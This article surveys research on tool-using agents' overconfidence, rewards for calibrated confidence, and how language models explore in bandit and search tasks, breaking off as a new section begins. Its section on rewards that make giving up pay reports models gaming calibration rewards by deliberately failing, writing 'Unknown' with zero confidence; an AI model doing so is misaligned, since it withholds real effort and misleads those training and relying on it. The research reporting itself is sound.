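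Most tests have no labels for single steps, and where labels exist, the finding can depend on how a correct step is defined. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between success at a step and an error-free start to the run. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 0.035 when a correct step only had to avoid moving away from the goal, and 0.395 when it had to move closer. Labels for whole tasks can also be wrong. In τ²-bench, success on 40 of the 114 shop tasks depends partly on GPT-4.1's judgment of the conversation, and the simulated customer may cause some failures.

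## Why are tool-using agents overconfident, and can training correct it?

Small agents that search for answers tend to state close to 100% confidence even when their answers are wrong, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. Rewarding accurate confidence can correct much of the problem. But if the reward is badly weighted, a model may learn to give up on hard questions, because a wrong answer stated with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. The training experiments described here used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest agents.

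### Search tools and code tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compares two kinds of tool. Evidence tools, such as web search, bring in outside information that may be irrelevant or wrong. Verification tools, such as a Python interpreter, run code and return a definite result or an error message.

The comparison tested one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings: without tools, with a tool that the prompt told it to use, and with the tool after reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that makes higher-reward behaviour more likely. For each setting, the table gives the model's average stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three, then its accuracy.

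| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 / 15.5% | 0.901 / 34.3% | 0.948 / 43.1% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 / 18.7% | 0.911 / 22.4% | 0.967 / 27.4% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 / 12.2% | 0.915 / 4.4% | 0.868 / 18.2% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 / 15.7% | 0.904 / 5.8% | 0.879 / 19.8% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 / 63.4% | 0.913 / 48.6% | 0.890 / 77.0% |

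Search made the model more confident in its mistakes, while code made it less confident. The differences between the first and last columns were statistically significant. But even after RL with a code tool, the model was about as confident in its wrong math answers as it had been in its wrong factual answers without any tool.

Confidence in wrong answers also doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, search and RL together nearly tripled accuracy. If the model without search was as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72 (0.879 − 0.155). With search and RL, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.528, so overall calibration probably improved, although the remaining mistakes came with more confidence. The code agent's ECE was 0.69 on both sets of AIME competition problems,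 about as bad as the search agent's 0.70 on HotpotQA.

### Possible causes

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often crashes, which gives the agent evidence of a mistake, while a search nearly always returns something. The agent may then assume that searching was enough, and mistake a passage that shares words with the question for one that supports the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the questions and the RL method changed along with the tool. A cleaner test would keep the questions fixed and vary only whether the search tool reports that it found nothing relevant.

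They also blame noise in the retrieved text, but one of their later results suggests that noise matters less. When they switched the 3-billion-parameter search agent from a local copy of Wikipedia to live web search, which they describe as noisier, its accuracy on a set of short factual questions rose from 34.8% to 76.2%, and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average stated confidence of roughly 0.96 with Wikipedia and 0.98 with web search. The agent was almost certain in both cases, and its calibration depended mainly on how often the search found the answer.

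Copying may also cause overconfidence, at least in scores based on token probabilities. Once a retrieved document is in the prompt, words copied from it are easy to predict, whether or not the document is relevant. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So et al., 2026) measured this effect in runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search agent. Tokens that also appeared in a retrieved document had log-probabilities 0.50 higher on average than other tokens, or about 1.6 times the probability. Removing the documents from the prompt lowered the log-probabilities of these tokens about twice as much as those of the others.

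Copying can't be the whole explanation even for token scores. Leaving out the copied tokens made scores vary more between runs on the same question, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kook and colleagues also didn't test stated confidence, which Xuan and colleagues measured.

Kook and colleagues chose answers more accurately by using their word overlap with retrieved documents than by using the model's token probabilities. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 and Tongyi-DeepResearch eight times per question on four sets of research questions, then chose each answer by a weighted vote across the runs. Each run's weight was the share of words in its final response that also appeared in the best-matching retrieved document. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, this was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority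 vote, while weighting by token probability gained 0.9 points.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Many tests and training rewards give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

When a benchmark gives 0 for both abstaining and answering wrongly, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. The primary source for this argument is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), and *Nature* published a later version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench (which tests software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A search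 tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. They propose stating a penalty for errors in the instructions, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above a chosen threshold.

The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it states high confidence. A right-or-wrong reward scores an answer the same whether the model states 5% or 99% confidence in it. Training therefore doesn't push the stated confidence toward any particular value, so it can drift.

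Training with a right-or-wrong reward can leave a model's stated confidence far from its accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions, some without the paragraphs needed to answer them, and asked for its confidence only after training. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. On six other sets of questions, training hardly changed its accuracy (53.3% to 53.9%) but raised its ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

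### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues corrected this by having the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer and subtracting the Brier score from the reward. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=Y-(c-Y)^2$$

As with any forecast, the expected Brier penalty is lowest when $c$ equals $p$, the true probability that the answer is right. Expanding it shows why:

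$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=c^2-2pc+p=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero at $c=p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the true probability is the best report. Subtracting the penalty from the expected value of $Y$, which is $p$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

A model that reports its confidence honestly earns $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40.

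With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 62.1% accuracy on the HotpotQA questions, about the same as before, and its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Its confidence scores improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, while stating 62.1% confidence for every answer would have given 0.235.

The training prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, which more than doubled the length of its responses. Without this analysis, the trained model's ECE was 0.09. The same instruction lowered the ordinarily trained model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

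### When giving up pays

Without the term for correctness, the highest possible reward is zero, and a model can always earn it by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of mathematics and reading questions. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, had the same effect.

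Adding a reward for correctness is enough only if the confidence term isn't too large. If a weight $k$ multiplies the Brier term, an honest attempt is worth

$$p-k\,p(1-p)$$

The expected reward is never negative for weights $k$ up to 1. For $k=2$, it is negative whenever the chance of success is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.12 from an honest attempt and 0 from a deliberate failure. With a logarithmic term of weight 1, deliberate failure has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below about 65%.

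Tan and colleagues tested $k=2$ on HotpotQA questions with some of the source paragraphs removed. Accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% under a reward for correctness alone. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote only "Unknown" with confidence 0. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy barely changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time, so training doesn't always lead a model to exploit the loophole.

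Closing the loophole doesn't always protect accuracy, either. One reward that met all of Tan and colleagues' conditions still cut accuracy on medium-difficulty DeepMath problems from 39.4% to 22.6%. It gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Across their tests, rewards with this kind of imbalance tended to make models less confident, while the opposite imbalance tended to make them more confident. A model that hasn't fully learned to report the true probability will tend to err in the direction that is penalized less.

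### Training search agents

Xuan and colleagues applied such rewards to agents that make several searches before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer. Two of the rewards were Brier rewards with weights of 1 and 1/3. The third, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), treats right and wrong answers separately:

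$$R_{\text{right}}=1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-c)^2\big),\qquad R_{\text{wrong}}=-\beta_2c^2$$

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, the formula is a Brier reward with weight $\beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by $1+\beta$. If they differ, the rule is no longer proper. For example, if $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 33% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

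The table shows results on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that the agents hadn't trained on. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, then AUROC. MASH is an earlier method that penalizes excessive searching.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.8% / 0.610 / 0.702 | 40.7% / 0.441 / 0.776 | 42.2% / 0.287 / 0.874 |
| MASH | 35.1% / 0.589 / 0.696 | 41.5% / 0.465 / 0.775 | 37.4% / 0.299 / 0.859 |
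| Brier, weight 1 | 21.2% / 0.027 / 0.983 | 24.4% / 0.050 / 0.940 | 33.1% / 0.036 / 0.973 |
| Brier, weight 1/3 | 35.8% / 0.203 / 0.740 | 40.5% / 0.177 / 0.798 | 40.1% / 0.127 / 0.912 |
| MSCR | 36.6% / 0.192 / 0.763 | 40.9% / 0.150 / 0.837 | 41.8% / 0.106 / 0.929 |

The Brier reward with weight 1 gave by far the best calibration, apparently because the agents gave up on many questions. The ECE, Brier score and AUROC of Qwen2.5-3B are exactly what an agent would get by stating 100% confidence on about 24% of the questions and answering the rest wrongly with 0% confidence. The same pattern fits its results on Natural Questions, where accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. There it would have stated 100% confidence on 31% of the questions and been right on only 71% of those. The ECE of 0.091 would then hide both the questions it gave up on and its remaining overconfidence.

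With a weight of 1, a calibrated agent shouldn't earn more by giving up than by trying, but it has little reason to try when success is unlikely. If it has a 10% chance of success and reports that honestly, its expected reward is only 0.01, compared with 0.07 for a weight of 1/3. If an overconfident agent states 50% for the same attempt, its expected reward is −0.15 with a weight of 1 and about +0.02 with a weight of 1/3. Early in training, when the agent is still overconfident, giving up can therefore earn more than trying. This doesn't always happen, since Damani and colleagues used the same reward on HotpotQA without losing accuracy.

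MSCR had the best balance of calibration and accuracy. Compared with the correctness-only reward, it lowered ECE for all three models on all three question sets, by up to 68%, and changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +8.2 percentage points. AUROC rose by 0.055 to 0.099. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of learning than the drop in ECE, because lowering every confidence score by the same amount would reduce ECE but leave AUROC unchanged. The agents were still far from calibrated on the kinds of question they had trained on, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.33.

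MSCR also had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the Brier reward with weight 1/3 in all nine cases. Xuan and colleagues credit the strict gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. But the Brier reward with weight 1/3 also has such a gap, since right answers earn at least 2/3 and wrong ones at most 0. The size of the weight could explain the difference just as well.

### New tools and new tasks

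Some of the improvement carried over when Xuan and colleagues connected the trained agents to live web search. Compared with correctness-only training, MSCR lowered ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on SimpleQA-verified from 0.213 to 0.175 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.204 to 0.176 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.140 to 0.034 for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.659 to 0.823 for Qwen2.5-3B but fell from 0.831 to 0.790 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.825 to 0.765 for Qwen3-4B.

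Xuan and colleagues also used the MSCR reward with a Qwen2.5-3B agent that runs Python code to solve mathematics problems. This tests whether the reward works with another kind of tool, but not whether calibration learned from searching carries over to mathematics. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, with almost no change in accuracy. On the much harder AIME problems, it fell from 0.692 to 0.573 for 2024 and from 0.687 to 0.519 for 2025. The agent solved only about a fifth of the AIME problems and remained severely overconfident on them.

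Calibration also weakened on new tasks in Damani and colleagues' experiments. The model with an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA averaged 0.21 on six other question sets, still much better than the ordinarily trained model's 0.46. But when the better-calibrated model gave several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

Training a model before RL to discuss its uncertainty also had a drawback. Damani and colleagues first trained a mathematics model on 500 worked examples with written analyses of uncertainty. On five unfamiliar sets of questions, this lowered ECE from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

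## Do language models explore enough in simple repeated choices?

Language models often explore too little in simple repeated choices. They tend to settle on an option that did well in the first few rounds, and in some runs they never go back to a better one. Reasoning before each choice helps, and so does summarizing past results as averages, but changes in the prompt's wording can undo the gain. Most of the evidence comes from bandit problems, such as the earlier choice between two search tools.

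### Greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling

The greedy rule tries each option once, then always picks the one with the best average so far. Suppose an agent has three search tools, A, B and C, which find the needed page 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. If A fails on its first try and B or C succeeds, a greedy agent will never use A again, because A's average stays at zero while the successful tool's average stays above zero. This happens with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), or 19.5%. In these runs, the agent then finds at least 0.2 fewer pages per search, on average, than it would with A, so the greedy rule's expected regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of searches.

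The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average. A common version, UCB1, picks the option with the highest value of

$$\text{UCB}_a=\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries across all options. An option's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it and grows slowly while the agent tries other options. The table shows the three tools after five searches. A and C were each tried once and failed, and B succeeded in two of its three tries.

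| Tool | True success rate | Tries | Average | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The greedy rule picks B from the sixth search on. UCB picks A or C for the sixth search, and it will eventually return to A because no option's bonus stays small forever. When success rates are fixed, UCB's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of tries.

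Thompson sampling explores by keeping a probability distribution over each option's success rate, drawing one value at random from each, and picking the option with the highest draw. If it starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, then given the record above it picks B 67% of the time and A and C about 16% each. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the draws increasingly favour the best option. Epsilon-greedy, a cruder method, follows the greedy rule but picks at random in a fixed share of rounds. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists all three among the standard ways to balance exploration and exploitation.

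### GPT-4 and the five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all released in 2023, on bandit problems. In the main test, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. After each press, a program added the result to the prompt and queried the model again, usually for 100 rounds.

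The prompts varied in five ways, with two versions of each, giving 32 designs. The story involved either buttons or online advertisements, and the instructions either hinted at the need to explore or stayed neutral. The model saw the history as either a raw list of results or a summary with the count and average for each option. It gave either one choice or a probability for every option, and it either answered at once or reasoned first. GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so the main test covered only ten of its possible setups, with ten runs of each.

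With so few runs, total reward was a poor guide to exploration. The median run of UCB earned about 3 more rewards than the median greedy run, while luck alone typically moves the total of a 100-round run by about 5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, here meaning runs where the agent never picks the best option in the second half. An agent that has dropped the best option can't discover its mistake, because it gets no more evidence about that option. They also measured how evenly the agent spread its choices by multiplying the least-used button's share of rounds by five, which gives 1 if the agent uses all five buttons equally.

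The table shows the results for three standard rules and three GPT-4 setups. A median reward of 0 equals the expected reward from always pressing a worse button, and 1 equals the expected reward from always pressing the best one.

| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
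| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more reward than UCB, even though half of its runs never chose the best button in the second half (a "suffix failure"). Other runs happened to find that button early and stayed with it. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4 earned much less than UCB. By contrast, when the setup gave probabilities, GPT-4 kept spreading its choices across the buttons and made little use of what it had learned.

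Only one setup avoided both faults. It used GPT-4 with the button story, a hint to explore, a summarized history and a reminder to reason before answering, with no randomness in the model's output. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds each, it had a suffix failure rate of 3%, compared with 12% for the same prompt with a raw history. Its median reward was 0.54, lower than the 0.65 with the raw history and the 0.60 of the greedy rule. The setup succeeded only in the sense that GPT-4 rarely stopped choosing the best option altogether, which should improve its reward in a longer test.

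The summary also gave the agent averages it would otherwise have had to work out itself. A program can easily compute five averages, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averages help little when there are so many options or situations that the agent encounters each one only a few times.

On an easier problem, with four buttons and a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 setups avoided suffix failures even though they behaved almost greedily. A test with a large gap may therefore make a greedy agent look like a good explorer.

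### Early commitment in newer models

GPT-5 also explored too little. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent repeatedly handed arithmetic questions to one of two helper agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B each did 30 runs of 50 rounds, and the prompt listed how often the agent had used each helper and how well each had done. In most runs, all three models gave nearly all the questions to one helper. They settled on that helper within the first few rounds, and often it was the worse one. The UCB algorithm used the better helper more often and kept checking the other.

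In this test, even a model that explores well will sometimes misjudge which helper is better. After 25 questions to each helper, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be 0.14, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. The stronger evidence of poor exploration is that the models stopped comparing the helpers so early. Models that stuck with the worse helper lost only five correct answers on average over 50 rounds, but that loss would grow with every further round.

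*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on repeated choices between two planets, X and Y, with 200 runs of 100 rounds per setting. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models nearly always started with X and often stuck with whichever planet rewarded them early. At temperature 0, the least random setting, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. This bias didn't lower their expected reward, because the two planets were equally good.

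When planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, Gemini 2.5 collected 74.2 rewards per run and GPT-4.1 collected 73.2, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. The models' habit of starting with X helped here, so putting the better planet second would be a harder test. The models had to answer with a single letter, so these results don't show how they would choose after reasoning.

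A higher temperature makes choices more random, but it doesn't direct them toward options the agent knows little about. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time and its reward fell to 50.1. Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found much the same strategy in nearly all settings. The language models updated their estimates slowly and almost always chose the option with the higher estimate.

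### Why Gemma 2 models missed good options

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated why Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, explore poorly. They gave the models text-based bandit problems from BanditBench, with 50 choices in each.

The most common cause was greediness. With ten options, the 2B model tried 40% of them and the two larger models tried 65%, averaged over 64 problems. The models did almost all of this exploration in the first ten steps, then kept returning to the best option they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With twenty options, the largest models tried 45%.

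Trying fewer options isn't always a mistake. With twenty options and 50 steps, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB, which has to spend 20 steps testing every option before it can concentrate on the good ones. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short test. Fifty steps are a fairer limit with five or ten options.

The second cause is frequency bias, a tendency to copy whichever action appears most often in the history, regardless of its reward. The researchers measured this by generating histories of random choices and repeating the last action up to 100 times. The 2B model picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. The larger model mostly lacked this bias but was strongly greedy.

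The third cause is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. Schmied and colleagues had the 27B model write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of each option and act on the result. Its calculation identified the correct option in 87% of cases. In those cases, the model still made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the correct choice only 21% of the time, according to the paper's detailed results. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.

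A choice counted as greedy if it had the highest UCB value among the options already tried, and as correct if it had the highest value of all. So when a greedy choice was incorrect, the correct option was one the model had never tried. The model could do the arithmetic for options it had tried, but it often failed to choose an untried option when the rule required it.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models choosing biochemical experiments mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. But how strongly they stated an intention to explore didn't correlate with how new or rare their chosen experiments were, and correlated only weakly with how much of the search space they covered. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. A developer therefore can't judge exploration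 by reading an agent's reasoning and should count what the agent tries.

### What fine-tuning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own reasoning, chose an option and received the bandit's reward, with a penalty of 5 if the program couldn't find a valid action in the text. After 30,000 updates, both models had lower regret. With ten options, the 2B model's coverage fell during the first 10,000 updates but ended 12 percentage points higher than it started.

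Training also weakened the 2B model's frequency bias. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, but the share remained high when there were many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues also say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the 87% and 58% figures come from the 27B model, which they did not fine-tune.

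Models trained with ordinary rewards still explored too little. Adding a bonus of 1 during training each time a model tried a new option raised coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Without training, the 27B model did almost as well as UCB when it was made to try every option once. This suggests that the larger model could use information about the options reasonably well, and that its main weakness was in collecting it.

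The benefit depended on written reasoning. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained one that reasoned first. Raising its response limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model. Imitation also worked: after training on 32,000 recorded UCB runs, the 2B model had about the same regret as UCB. Imitation needs a good rule to copy, which exists for bandits but not for most agent tasks. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) later compared imitation with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning carried over more reliably to new kinds of bandit.

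The same approach helped in tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the situation. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the 2B model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0. The model needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to do well.

### Comparison with people

People explore in two ways, and the difference matters for judging models. Random exploration adds noise to every choice. Directed exploration favours the options about which the person is most uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated the two by fitting this formula to sequences of choices:

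$$P(a)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,[Q_a+\phi S_a+\rho L_a]\big)$$

$Q_a$ is the estimated reward of option $a$, $S_a$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $L_a$ is 1 if the agent chose $a$ in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ means more random exploration, a positive $\phi$ means directed exploration, and a positive $\rho$ means the agent tends to repeat its last choice.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and there is no habit. If two options are equally uncertain and one looks 5 points worse, the agent still picks the worse one 27% of the time, which is random exploration. If both look equally good but the uncertainty is 12 points for one and 2 for the other, the agent picks each half the time when $\phi=0$, and picks the more uncertain one 88% of the time when $\phi=1$.

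The first task had two options with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds, with human data from 45 people. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people did. Asking them to think out loud moved them closer to the human pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, showed more directed exploration and less randomness than people did at its high setting.

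These differences barely show up in a simple count of choices. People chose the option with the best average 89% of the time, UCB 91%, and the models between 84% and 96%. Regret was also low for all of them, differing by about one poor choice. An agent can therefore explore at a seemingly normal rate but use its exploratory choices on options it already has enough information about.

The second task was harder, with four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that was poor at round 20 could be the best at round 150. The 31 people in this task had the lowest regret of all. Reasoning lowered the models' regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms, which assume that averages stay fixed. But the models still showed almost no effective directed exploration. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, $\phi$ was negative,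 which means they tended to avoid the options they knew least about, even though those options might have improved since the models last tried them.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly exploration declined as models gained experience in the two-option task. It hardly declined in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but declined too fast in o3-mini, so even this one study does not support a general claim that language models explore too little. As in Wang's experiment, changing the temperature had no systematic effect on strategy.

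*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Pressing earns nothing, so the player has no reason to exploit. The best possible player would identify the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the task did so in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as they did.

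To measure the loss from poor sampling, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the evidence a player had gathered. The rest of the shortfall came from poor use of that evidence. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as people did, but every model sampled worse than people, significantly so for all but one.

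The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently seems most likely to be biased. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. It would have scored well on a count of different buttons tried, but it learned little from its presses.

### When option names carry meaning

UCB uses only numbers, while a language model also reads the names of the options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured how much those names matter by testing Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The names were random strings, words for rank such as "Highest", adjectives such as "Phenomenal", or realistic descriptions such as "Arid Desert" for a field. Helpful names matched the rewards, while misleading names were swapped between the best and worst options.

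The table shows regret when the model recommended clothes to a user. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst. Each pair of numbers gives the regret with helpful names, then with misleading ones. UCB's regret was 0.15 regardless of the names.

| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
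| Realistic descriptions | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Adjectives | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Rewards in this version had no randomness, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Yet when the options had misleading rank words as names, OLMo chose the worst option every time. Qwen3 matched UCB almost exactly when the names were random strings, so it could explore, but a suggestive name could stop it. OLMo explored poorly even with neutral names, although its regret fell from 0.47 to 0.29 when the prompt explicitly described the task as a bandit problem.

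Most of the misleading names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Its regret stayed at 0.27 or below in every case except the realistic clothing descriptions, where it reached 0.56. The same model was by far the worst calibrated in ConfidenceBench, so poor calibration on questions doesn't necessarily mean poor exploration. However, the test made exploration easy because the prompt included the average reward of each option. Each condition also had only ten runs, which is enough to establish the very large effects but not the small ones.

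Relying on names can be sensible, since in real work a tool called "search_orders" probably does search orders. With helpful names, Qwen3 and OLMo often had lower regret than UCB because they skipped the bad options. But an agent tested only with accurate names may appear to learn from results when it is mostly following the names. Swapping or scrambling the names in a test would reveal this.

The models also explored much more when rewards were negative, unless they were already trying every option. Austin and colleagues compared rewards of 75, 50 and 25 with rewards of −25, −50 and −75. They subtracted 100 from each reward, so the best option and the differences between options stayed the same. Qwen3 and OLMo became far more likely to leave their first option as soon as its reward dropped below zero. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models compare rewards with a scale learned from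 their training text, on which any positive number may be good enough.

Warning the models that names might mislead them increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it considerably. Both changes usually lowered regret when names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. The effect's size varied widely between models and tasks, so the instruction can't replace a rule that sets exploration in proportion to the agent's uncertainty.

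### Tests of stronger models

An experiment from October 2026 included more capable models, though with little or no reasoning and far more options than a typical bandit problem. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) let each model take 60 noisy, simulated laboratory measurements to find a good protein among 160,000 candidates. After each result, the model could measure a new protein or repeat an earlier measurement to check whether a high reading was luck.

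On a computer-generated set of candidates, two simple scripted rules used 24% and 38% of their measurements to remeasure candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%, and all three ended with a worse candidate than either rule did. Opus 4.7 did worse mainly because it never measured better candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as well as the simpler rule but often chose a candidate based on a single lucky reading.

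## Do agents explore enough in larger tasks?

Several models from 2025 explored too little in larger tasks and found worse solutions than search rules a few lines long. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better in at least one setting, unfamiliar puzzle games, where GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person. Such models still show signs of settling for their first idea in open-ended research work. In all these tasks, unlike in a small bandit problem, an agent cannot try every option a few times, because there are too many or because it must pass through one to reach the next.

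### Three searches on a budget

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a fixed number of queries, from 36 to 60, to find the best solution they could. The score is the best value found in any query, as a share of the highest possible value. A poor query therefore costs nothing except the chance to make a different one. Each of the three tasks came with a simple rule, or baseline, for comparison:

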